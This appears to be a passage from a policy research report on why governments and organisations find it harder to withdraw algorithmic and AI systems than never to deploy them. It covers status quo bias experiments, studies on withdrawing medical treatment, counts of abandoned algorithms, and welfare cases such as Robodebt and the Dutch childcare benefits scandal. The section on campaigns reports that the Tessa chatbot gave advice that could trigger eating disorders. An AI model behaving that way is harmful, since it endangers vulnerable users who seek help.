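William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated status quo bias experimentally in 1988. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of their scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans. In one scenario, a safety commission has to divide its research budget between cars and highways, and participants choose among four splits. Some participants read only this, while others also read that one of the splits, such as 70% for cars and 30% for highways, was the current one. The odds of choosing a split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current one as when it would have been a change.

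The bias also appeared in choices between investments and between college jobs, but hardly at all when participants chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and has a predictable result. Participants could imagine costs and surprises in the other changes, even though the scenarios mentioned none. These experiments may therefore partly measure a sensible guess about switching costs. People could make the same guess about a proposal to remove a scoring tool, and an office could test how much of the resistance depends on it by publishing a credible estimate of the cost.

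Car insurance provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues describe research from 1993 on two American states. Pennsylvania's standard policy gave drivers a full right to sue after an accident, and they could give up part of it for a lower premium, but 75% kept the full right. New Jersey's standard policy gave drivers a limited right, and only 20% paid more for the full one. Nobody assigned drivers to states at random, but it would be surprising if tastes differed that much across a state border. The gap is what we would expect if people are much more reluctant to give up a right they have than to go without one they never had.

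### Medicines that cost too much for what they do

Health services regularly face a choice much like the welfare director's. A medicine works and some patients already take it, but an assessment finds that the money would do more good elsewhere. The service can refuse the medicine to new patients, stop it for existing ones, or do both. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has sometimes refused such medicines to new patients only. Exempting people already in place from a new rule in this way is called grandfathering.

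Lawerman-van de Wetering, van Exel and Brouwer (2017), in *The Challenge of Conditional Reimbursement*, asked 1,169 members of the Dutch public and 90 policymakers to choose between treatments that differed in several respects. With everything else equal, both groups preferred a treatment that the basic insurance package already covered to one that it did not. *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2022) reports that many respondents had said beforehand that present coverage was unimportant. The study is unusual in including policymakers, since most of the evidence on stopping comes from people who will never have to do it. But choosing which treatment to fund is only an indirect measure of whether people find it acceptable to take one away.

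Strand's group then asked about this directly in *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2024). They randomly assigned 1,404 people in Britain to different versions of one story. In the basic version, a public health agency considers withdrawing a medicine for a serious disease from patients who are "currently undergoing and experiencing the benefits" of it. An independent assessment has found the medicine not cost-effective, and continuing to pay for it would mean cuts to other treatments. In the withholding version, the patients are seeking the treatment and would benefit from it. In another version, a physician decides to withdraw it. Participants then said whether the decision was acceptable.

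Only 18.3% accepted withdrawal by the agency, while 29.2% accepted withholding. This gap of 11 percentage points is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it persisted when the researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check. The researchers had predicted that people would accept withdrawal less readily from a physician than from an agency, but 25.0% accepted it from a physician. They suggest that the public may see doctors as more legitimate decision makers, but the difference between physician and agency was no longer statistically significant without the inattentive participants.

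The researchers had planned a fourth group, which would have judged a physician's decision to withhold the medicine, but a programming error forced them to drop it, leaving 1,067 people in the analysis. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gap between stopping and not starting is the same for physicians as for agencies. It can still compare an agency that stops with one that never starts, which is the comparison that matters most for public software.

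However, participants also rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and on that scale the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The two results are compatible if the shift is small and concentrated among people who are close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose that 11 in every 100 people would call withdrawal unacceptable but withholding acceptable, that each of them would rate withholding one point higher, and that everyone else would rate the two the same. The average rating for withholding would then be only 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 350 people in each group.

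If this explanation is right, the experiment shows a mild reluctance to stop that is enough to change some people's answers from yes to no. That can still matter politically, because a council vote or a petition also forces a yes or a no. But the experiment does not support the stronger claim that stopping is much harder than never starting. Most participants rejected both decisions, and the 71% who would not accept withholding is a much larger figure than the 11-point gap between withholding and withdrawal.

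### Why the same people gave a different answer

After the story, participants rated their agreement with eleven general statements, also on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read about withdrawing saw statements about withdrawing, and the others saw the same statements about withholding. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* (Strand, Sandman and colleagues, 2025) reports that average support for rationing was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.61 for withdrawing and 3.57 for withholding.

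| Statement | Withdraw | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable if the treatment is not medically effective | 6.04 | 5.84 |
| Acceptable if it is effective but not cost-effective | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Should happen after a trial in which it worked for the patient, while its cost-effectiveness is uncertain | 3.16 | 2.82 |
| Acceptable if it is not cost-effective and doctor and patient had agreed on this beforehand | 4.38 | 3.99 |
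| Easier if the patient can have an alternative | 5.50 | 5.26 |

Withdrawing got significantly more agreement than withholding on every statement in the table except the second, where the two were level. People may prefer trying a treatment and then stopping it to never trying it, because the patient gets a chance to find out whether it works. If the public thinks about AI systems this way, a director might find it easier to defend a trial that ends badly than a refusal to run one.

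Strand and colleagues attribute the conflict between their papers to how they asked the questions. The 2024 story describes one decision in detail, including what else the money could buy, and participants had to judge that decision. The statements are short and general, and each participant could imagine a different case. People may therefore endorse equal treatment in general but still resist a particular withdrawal. The welfare director's critics would face a similar problem if most of the public agreed that the office should drop bad tools but objected to dropping this one.

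But the papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The second statement in the table covers nearly the same question as the story, and neither paper found a significant difference on a seven-point scale. The reluctance to withdraw appears only when people have to answer yes or no. The overall average in the 2025 paper is a weak test because it mixes views about what is acceptable with views about what is psychologically easy. It also includes the 337 people whom the 2024 paper left out because of the programming error, who were probably about half of those who answered about withholding.

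The statement about prior agreements is the most useful one for policy. Agreement with withdrawing a treatment that works but costs too much rises from 2.68 without a prior understanding to 4.38 with one, or from clear disapproval to slightly above the midpoint. No other circumstance made it broadly acceptable to ration a treatment because of its cost. Comparing 4.38 with 3.99 is less informative and a little odd, because doctors and patients rarely make agreements about withholding a treatment that hasn't begun.

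The idea came from the 2022 interviews with eight Swedish physicians and six representatives of patient organisations, who said that withdrawal was easier when the doctor had explained the conditions before treatment began. They also stressed the need for alternatives, and one representative compared withdrawal without a replacement to "throwing someone into an abyss". But the British participants were judging an agreement between other people and were not losing a medicine that worked for them, so the rating is better evidence of whether bystanders would support a withdrawal than of whether patients would accept it without protest. An agency would also have to decide whom to make the agreement with. It could warn the vendor and the departments that spend the recovered money, but the wider public may never hear of the terms.

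### Where stopping really is different

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that people who treat stopping as worse than never starting are usually mistaken, though none of these experiments shows this by itself. Their test is based on the equivalence thesis, which holds that, all else being equal, if doctors may withhold a treatment, they may also withdraw it.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of Theo, an invented infant with a genetic disorder who receives a scarce and very expensive medicine. A month later he suffers a brain injury that would have disqualified him had it happened before treatment began, but his doctors are reluctant to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues ask what difference the first month could make, given that the medicine is no more justified for Theo than for another child with the same injury. They also argue that treating withdrawal as worse than never starting has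 an absurd result, because doctors who refuse to withdraw a ventilator might feel entitled to leave it off if it became disconnected by accident. Similarly, a director might refuse to switch off the fraud tool but be relieved if a server failure shut it down.

The philosopher Lars Ursin objects that patients build activities and plans around a treatment they already have, so taking it away restricts them more than never providing it. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that all else is not equal when patients have made such plans, so the objection does not refute the thesis. They add that it has little force for unconscious adults or newborns, who have made no plans around the ventilator. But their reply makes the thesis less useful for software. A city that has hired teachers with the money its fraud tool recovers has made the kind of plans Ursin describes, and most tools that have run for several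 years will have similar plans built around them.

Under the exceptions that Wilkinson and colleagues allow, a patient's or family's objection to losing a treatment carries weight when the decision is mainly about that patient's interests, but much less when the reason for stopping is that other people need the money.

Whether a patient owns a treatment depends on the kind of treatment. Someone whose artificial leg is taken back by a health service to save money has a stronger complaint than someone who never received one, because the makers fitted the leg to that person, who expected to keep it. A prescription gives the patient no such claim to future supplies. A speech program that a council has tuned to one disabled resident's voice is rather like the leg, while a fraud score that a vendor recalculates every month is like the prescription. Removing a pacemaker against the patient's will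 is an exception because it invades the body, and ordinary administrative software has no equivalent.

Judged by these exceptions, most of the 11-point gap in the 2024 experiment looks like withdrawal aversion. The medicine needs continual supply, so nobody owns it, and stopping it involves no operation. Existing patients may object more strongly than new ones, but cost is the reason for stopping, so their objections should not settle the matter. But participants may also have had a good reason to favor existing patients. The story describes these patients as already experiencing the benefits, and a participant could reasonably trust an observed benefit more than a predicted one, even when the researchers meant the two to be equal.

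### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, a tendency that should make withdrawal easier. In the five studies, as described in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, participants had to predict real outcomes, such as how well MBA students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from each American state. Some first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a human, and others watched both or neither. All then chose whose forecasts to rely on. Seeing the algorithm perform made people less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

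This is nearly the reverse of status quo bias, because experience with the algorithm made participants less willing to use it. But the participants did not depend on its forecasts. They had no staff to retrain and no budget that assumed it would continue, so they lost only accuracy by rejecting it. The studies therefore measure people's trust in a fallible tool, and provide little evidence about whether they would give up one they had come to depend on.

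Some later experiments found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people rely on a computer's advice more than they should. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews both kinds of result and notes that nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated, open-ended conversations. That is a large gap, because most people now use AI this way. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23. A vendor that wanted to keep a failing tool in place could presumably use the same methods.

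Outside the laboratory, people have become less accepting of AI decisions as they have had more contact with the technology. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from before and after generative AI became widespread. The share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from about 24% to 30%, and average acceptance dropped in five of seven scenarios. Support was lowest for AI decisions about hiring, releasing prisoners and ending therapy. The surveys had no comparison group unaffected by the boom, so they cannot show whether people had seen AI make mistakes or had only read more about it.

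Algorithm aversion, the tendency to turn against a fallible algorithm, can help remove a harmful system only if people see its errors. In the welfare office, the investigators see some of them because they investigate people who turn out to be innocent, while the budget committee sees the recovered money. The aversion may therefore be strongest among junior staff and weakest among the people who could end the contract.

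### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare removing an AI system with deciding not to adopt it. Studies of AI usually test whether people prefer a machine or a human, without varying which of the two currently does the job. Studies of stopping versus not starting are nearly all about medicine, so the psychological part of the claim that AI is harder to withdraw than to never deploy relies on analogy.

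*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) would be easy to adapt into a test of withdrawal. It asked 987 Americans whether an AI program or public servants should decide welfare claims. The AI would shorten the usual eight-week wait by one to six weeks but would wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more claims. People who answered from their own point of view would trade about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and welfare claimants were more averse to the AI than other people were. To test withdrawal, researchers could tell half of the participants that public servants now handle the claims and the other half that the AI has done so for three years, while keeping the waiting times and error rates the same for both.

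The AI should get more support from participants who think it is already in use if people are averse to withdrawal, and less if familiarity with its errors turns people against it. Given what happened in the Swedish group's experiments, the researchers would need to collect yes-or-no answers as well as ratings. They would also need to say what removal would cost, so that participants did not have to guess. They could also tell some participants that the AI's licence will lapse next month unless the agency renews it. If those participants were more willing to let the system go, reluctance to withdraw it would have more to do with the act of removal than with the system itself.

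## Counts of abandoned algorithms

Three research teams have collected cases in which organisations gave up automated decision systems or other AI, and in each collection at least half of the systems were already in use. The high share of withdrawals seems odd if withdrawing a system is harder than never deploying it, but it mostly reflects how the researchers found their cases.

### Cancelled government systems

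Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, and ran keyword searches for news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They found 61 cases, including 33 in North America and 32 in policing and law. They did not expect the list to be complete, since one aim was to learn what the public could easily find.

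Governments stopped 31 of the 61 systems after implementing them, 9 after a pilot or test and 3 during development. The other 18 cases are bans and moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive. These cases are the closest to non-deployment, but they warn that police in some of these places may already have tried the technology through an outside supplier such as Clearview AI. If so, some of the 18 belong with the pilots or even the withdrawals. Pilots can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, as when one German state tried predictive policing software for four years before deciding against it.

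The team also recorded every factor that contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Number of the 61 cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting by journalists | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official worries about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
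| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

These numbers add up to 147, an average of about 2.4 factors per case. Doubts about whether the system worked are the most common factor, which does not fit well with deLeon's view that ideology matters more than performance when governments end programmes. However, officials may find it easier to say that a system did not work than that it was unfair.

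"Legal action" covers nine cases in which a city council passed a ban and ten legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and one became unnecessary because the agency stopped using the system first. These figures don't show how often legal challenges succeed, because Redden and colleagues were looking for cancelled systems, and a lawsuit that failed and left the system running would not have met their criteria.

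Of the 31 systems that governments stopped after implementation, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. These figures are weak evidence that officials withdraw systems to avoid blame, because a search through news reports over-represents withdrawals that made the news, and the collection has no comparison group of systems that stayed in use despite bad press.

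### Campaigns that won and campaigns that lost

Johnson and colleagues did include algorithms that were still in use. They read every entry in three databases of harm caused by algorithms, asked campaigners and academics for more cases, and searched further for cases outside the West. From these they chose 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. When they wrote the paper, 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned and the other 16 were still in use.

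This does not show a 60% success rate. The team chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so the count includes PredPol, a predictive policing tool used by dozens of American police departments.

From the timelines, Johnson and colleagues identified six phases, which can overlap, repeat or fail to occur:

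1. Discovery: people learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence by testing its outputs or by requesting documents about its design.
3. Dissemination: they take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, often by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or gives it up, or a court or legislature forces the issue.
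6. Death: the owner moves to another way of working, and the people harmed seek redress.

A chatbot called Tessa went through most of these phases in a week. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had offered it since February 2022 to people worried about food and their bodies. In May 2023 the radio network NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they voted to unionise, and that it planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice president of the charity accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the charity announced it would shut Tessa down.

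Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily, but few publicly explained why. When the algorithm had been in use, most owners did not reconsider the decisions already made with it. Vendors that lost one customer often kept selling the product to others, so a withdrawal that looks complete from inside one agency may barely change the product's total use.

### What made the difference

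Johnson and colleagues then compared algorithms that fell within days with ones that lasted months or years, and drew out seven factors.

| Factor | What favoured abandonment |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected used the product themselves |
| Value proposition | The owner's purpose was clear enough for critics to dispute |
| Dependencies | Few other processes relied on the algorithm |
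| Public notice | The owner announced the algorithm before using it |
| Access | Outsiders could test it |
| Visibility of criticism | Critics won press coverage or a post spread widely |
| Law and oversight | Lawmakers were willing to pass an outright ban |

The difference between users and subjects probably matters most for government software. Someone who chats with Tessa knows that it exists, can see what it writes and can post a screenshot. When a risk-scoring tool ranks a claimant's file, the claimant may not know that the tool exists or what score it gave, and the agency that reads the score has little reason to complain on the claimant's behalf. This fits the collective-action argument that a tool's survival depends on whether the people it harms can find one another.

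The factors tend to occur together. Tessa had direct users, could be tested by anyone, and was a separate product that few other processes relied on. A benefits algorithm usually has the opposite features, so comparing the two cannot show which feature matters. The study is also a qualitative analysis of themes and does not estimate the size of any factor's effect.

In one of the 40 cases, British exam boards used an algorithm during the 2020 pandemic to set students' A-level grades, which universities rely on for admissions. The students were the algorithm's subjects rather than its users, and a great deal depended on its output. Yet the boards withdrew the grades a week after the results came out, following protests in several countries, and used teachers' assessments instead. Dependence on a system may therefore do little to prevent its withdrawal when its subjects know about it and a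 substitute is ready. One case is limited evidence for this, but it is a better test than another chatbot case would be.

Private complaints seem to achieve less than public ones. After a user's post showing that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin went viral, the company invited him to a call. He came away believing it was serious about fixing the problem, but the public never learned what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that disputes settled privately were less likely to end in a solution or in abandonment. But if a private complaint led a company to remove something quietly, researchers who rely on public documents would probably never hear about it.

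### Courts and bans

Every algorithm that a court or an executive agency forced out took much longer to withdraw, often several years, than those their owners dropped by choice. Court cases are also expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement. Johnson and colleagues conclude that passing new laws to ban a type of algorithm takes far less time and money than asking courts to apply old ones. Somerville, Massachusetts, voted 11 to 0 to ban its employees from using facial recognition.

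This comparison makes bans look quicker than they are. Redden and colleagues found that years of campaigning had come before the nine council bans in their collection, and a count that starts with the bill leaves those years out. Bans and lawsuits also tend to deal with systems at different stages. Somerville acted before the technology was in use, so no department had to replace it, while the Idaho lawsuit concerned a working system that set people's budgets. Some of the difference in speed may therefore reflect the asymmetry this report examines, that preventing a system's use is easier than ending it. A fairer test would compare lawsuits only with bans that removed systems already in use, and count the time from the first public complaint.

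### Incident reports and the people who build AI

Chappidi and Singh started from a much larger source, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field describing each organisation's response for 13 words, such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", which left 143 entries. After reading them, they removed 52 in which no AI system had been abandoned, for example because the owner had updated it or brought it back. Organisations had abandoned 77 of the remaining 91 systems (85%) after deployment. About 5% ended as proposals and another 5% during a pilot.

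Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or about privacy and security, contributed to abandonment in 81 of the 91 cases. Lack of resources contributed in only 4. Chappidi and Singh note that the repository relies on public reports, which mostly concern deployed systems and may not reveal what happened inside the organisation. A journalist can document a biased result more easily than a project's lack of money.

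To find less visible cases, the researchers surveyed people who commission, design, build or monitor AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had been deployed. The reasons also differed from those in the more visible cases. Respondents mostly mentioned technical problems, such as too little reliable data, as well as shortages of money or staff and changes in what the organisation wanted.

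They also named five systems that went ahead although, in their view, the organisation should have dropped them:

- a tool for summarising press coverage of Congress and public policy
- a tool for predicting software bugs from troubleshooting logs
- a language model to help manage security vulnerabilities
- a tool for extracting details from leases
- a system for detecting disease outbreaks

Respondents thought the right time to stop was during development for four of the five, and before development began for the lease tool. The respondent who described the lease tool had warned that it might invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

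These accounts are one-sided, and the people who wanted to continue might tell them differently. Still, they complicate the claimed asymmetry between withdrawing a system and never deploying it. A project can have a client, a budget and a senior supporter long before anyone uses it, so some of the resistance to withdrawal may begin when an organisation commits to building a system. In that case, refusing a proposal would be easy, cancelling a half-built system harder, and withdrawing a deployed one harder still. The three collections can't test this because they don't measure how strongly people resisted at each stage.

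### Why the records are full of withdrawals

Suppose organisations consider 1,000 proposals for AI systems, quietly drop 700, deploy the other 300, and later withdraw 30 of those. They drop 70% of proposals but withdraw only 10% of deployed systems, a sevenfold difference in rates.

Hardly anyone outside an organisation hears when it drops a proposal, so public records contain only 2 of the 700 dropped proposals. Withdrawals tend to follow complaints, press coverage or lawsuits, so the records contain 28 of the 30 withdrawals. A researcher who searches the records finds 30 cases, 28 of them (93%) abandoned after deployment. The count is correct, but the 93% mostly reflects which cases became public.

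The same 30 records could also come from organisations that withdraw systems at a higher rate than they refuse them. Suppose organisations drop only 20 of the 1,000 proposals, deploy the other 980 and later withdraw 98. They withdraw 10% of deployed systems but drop only 2% of proposals, so the withdrawal rate is five times the refusal rate. If the records contain 2 of the 20 dropped proposals and 28 of the 98 withdrawals, the researcher again finds that 93% of cases came after deployment. The high share of withdrawals in the records is therefore not evidence for or against the asymmetry.

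Chappidi and Singh's survey suggests roughly how uneven public records might be. Their repository cases include 77 systems abandoned after deployment and 14 abandoned earlier, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. In the survey, the ratio was 1 to 11. If the survey had the true mix, a withdrawal would be about 60 times as likely to enter the repository as a project that ended earlier. The first invented example assumes an even larger imbalance, of more than 300. Twelve cases from volunteers are not enough to establish the survey-based figure of 60, and replacing one earlier ending with a withdrawal would roughly halve it. But only a very large error would eliminate the imbalance.

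Even the true rates would not show whether owners withdraw too few systems. In the first example, owners withdrew 30 of 300 deployed systems. That rate of 10% was right if those 30 were the only systems that did more harm than good, but if 120 did, at least 90 harmful systems stayed in use.

### The nearest thing to a full register

To calculate these rates, researchers need a list of every system that organisations have considered or used, including the ones nobody complained about. Redden and colleagues found that most of the government bodies they studied published no such list.

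American federal agencies come closest to counting abandoned algorithms. Each year they must list their "use cases", the particular purposes for which they develop, buy or use AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), requires the list to include use cases in development, in pilots, in operation and retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

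Agencies had retired roughly 9% of the approximately 3,600 use cases in the 2025 federal AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* separately counts 314 retired out of 3,611. But 9% understates how quickly use cases end. Under the rules, a retired use case must have appeared in the previous year's inventory, so retirements should be compared with the 2024 list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth between the two years, which implies about 2,140 entries in 2024. The 314 retirements are about 15% of those.

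The Department of Veterans Affairs retired an even higher share. MeriTalk reports that the department had 229 use cases in 2024 and retired 72 in 2025, or about 31% if all 72 came from the 2024 list. Some of these retirements may have happened earlier, because the *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* had told agencies to keep retired use cases in their inventories.

If only a quarter of the 314 had been in use, federal agencies would have ended about 78 working systems. That is about as many as Chappidi and Singh found in a decade of incident reports. Many withdrawals might then be routine, which would weaken the claim that withdrawal is generally hard.

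Researchers cannot tell from the inventory whether that is so, because OMB counts a use case as retired when its "development and/or use" has ended. A prototype that never worked gets the same label as a tool that staff relied on for years. Researchers could look up each retired use case's stage in the previous inventory, but some agencies leave out the identifiers that would link the two lists. Brookings matched entries by agency and name instead, and could link more than 1,000, or roughly half of the 2024 list.

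Agencies may also delete a retired use case after reporting it once, and they need not report a proposal that an official turns down before development or purchasing begins. On the form, agencies report when a use case became operational, but not when or why it ended. Researchers therefore cannot use the form to work out how long an agency kept using a system after learning that it did harm.

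## Case histories: welfare and child-protection algorithms

For a handful of welfare and child-protection systems, courts, official inquiries and journalists have worked out when the owner first learned of harm and when it stopped using the system. Like the collections of abandoned algorithms, this group over-represents scandals and lawsuits, but it is still the best evidence on how long owners kept using their systems after learning of harm, how they defended them and what made them stop.

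### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency pays most benefits fortnightly and expects recipients to report their earnings for each fortnight. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, it compared those reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two disagreed and the person did not send in payslips, software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and then correctly reported no income during six months on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The agency would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

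In late 2014, before the cabinet approved the scheme, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow the government to calculate debts in this way. The government went ahead in 2015, expecting to save more than A$1 billion, and automated most of the process in 2016. By January 2017 people who had received false debts were telling their stories in the press and online.

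The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described how ministers and officials defended the scheme. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, had warned on television that people with debts might go to prison. When claimants complained publicly, he used information about them to discourage others from speaking, which the commission called an abuse of power. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who in 2017 recommended improvements to the scheme but did not address its legality. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against the averaging method, but the department accepted each decision without appealing, so the question did not reach a court.

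Victoria Legal Aid challenged Australia's Robodebt scheme in court in 2019. The government cancelled the first plaintiff's debt, which left her with little to sue over, but a second case followed. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that the debts had no lawful basis. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income in November and conceded the second case a week later. By then, nearly five years had passed since the first legal warning and almost three since the public outcry.

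The replacement was simple. Before raising a debt, staff had to obtain evidence, such as payslips or bank statements, of what the person had earned each fortnight.

Paying people back took much longer. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation to refunds of about A$751 million, after finding that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from some 433,000 people. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that led to a second class action, which the government agreed to settle in 2025 for A$475 million. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), that settlement was approved in June 2026, and Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due a payment, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax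 free*. The bill that protects their payments passed the Senate on 17 September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). At that point, the company that had financed the lawsuit was still challenging its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

A scheme that collects money unlawfully becomes more expensive to end every month it runs. If an agency unlawfully collects A$20 million a month, it owes A$60 million after three months and A$720 million after three years. Delay increases the refunds but also postpones them, which suits a minister who expects to have left the post by then. An agency that never deploys the scheme has nothing to refund, which is one reason stopping is politically harder than never starting. Stopping makes the refunds harder to deny, but the agency owes them either way, so they are a poor reason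 to keep the system. The cost of retraining investigators, by contrast, arises only if the scheme stops.

### Two Dutch systems

Dutch authorities gave up two fraud-detection systems at about the same time. The systems had different owners and ended in different ways, though accounts in English often confuse them.

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from municipalities, the tax office and benefit agencies to flag addresses for possible fraud. The Dutch social affairs ministry ran it in particular neighbourhoods, most of them poor, at the request of local authorities. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, objected in 2014 that it could hardly think of any personal data the rules would exclude. The government kept the risk model secret, saying fraudsters would otherwise learn to avoid it.

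A coalition of civil liberties groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union later joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because it was too opaque for anyone to check how the system reached its results. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

Ministers had little to lose by accepting the ruling. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had uncovered no new cases of fraud, so no budget depended on it. Rotterdam had already pulled out of its SyRI project that summer. Nobody received compensation, because the case was about the law rather than individual losses. But the idea survived in a law on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which the Dutch senate approved in 2024 and opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

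The other system belonged to the tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits. Frimpong describes a self-learning model, used from 2013 to 2019, that flagged benefit applications as possibly fraudulent. It counted dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. High-scoring applications went to an official, so the model helped determine which families officials examined, but not what happened to them next. Officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, and they sometimes stopped payments to every parent who used a suspected childcare agency. Withdrawing the model alone would have left most of this harsh treatment in place.

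In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, wrote that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. In August the National Ombudsman published much the same conclusion about some 230 families. The administration neither paid them nor looked for other affected parents. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, as did reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws.

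According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 put the number of wrongly accused families at about 26,000. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By then the government had promised each victim €30,000, but Frimpong reports that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments in 2021. The number of recognised victims later passed 40,000, and the compensation process was still running in 2025.

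In both the Netherlands and Australia, governments were blamed for keeping a fraud control, whereas Weaver's account of blame avoidance would predict that ministers suffer for removing one. But the punishment was not overwhelming, since the party of the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, came first in the election two months after his cabinet resigned. A minister who sees trouble coming could reasonably guess that keeping quiet for another year carries a modest risk.

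### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of help disabled and elderly people received with tasks such as bathing and eating. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. From January 2016, the state fed the nurses' assessments into software that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

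State officials presented the new method as more objective than the nurses. Yet Johnson and colleagues note that nobody in the state could explain to one beneficiary why her hours had fallen. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that once lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas could question the people responsible, they found that the software had not handled diabetes properly and that a coding error involving cerebral palsy had given some people too few hours.

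In May 2018 a state judge struck down the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting the rule behind it, not directly because of these errors. The department issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, but the judge blocked that too. At the start of 2019 the department moved to another standardised assessment with fixed standards for each task, although beneficiaries had asked for a return to nurses' discretion. The lawsuit had sought to end the algorithm and did not seek damages for months of missed care.

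Idaho's dispute took longer, but the people involved fared better while it lasted. In 2011 the state used a formula to cut the Medicaid budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, and refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret". The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in January 2012. Once its lawyers obtained the formula, they found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records collected to build it, because the data contained errors. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that relying on such an unreliable tool violated the participants' right to due process. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a new one.

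During the case, the court ordered Idaho to restore the budgets it had cut, so each further month of argument cost the state money. In Arkansas, the early court order protected only the people who had sued, so delay still saved the state money at the expense of others who needed care. This difference in who bore the loss from delay matters more than the length of the cases, four years in one and about two in the other.

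Idaho and Arkansas could both fairly say they needed some way to divide a limited budget. This reliance explains why neither could switch off its software without replacing it, but not why Idaho guarded its formula or why Arkansas tried to bring its algorithm back after losing.

### Oregon's screening tool and the one it copied

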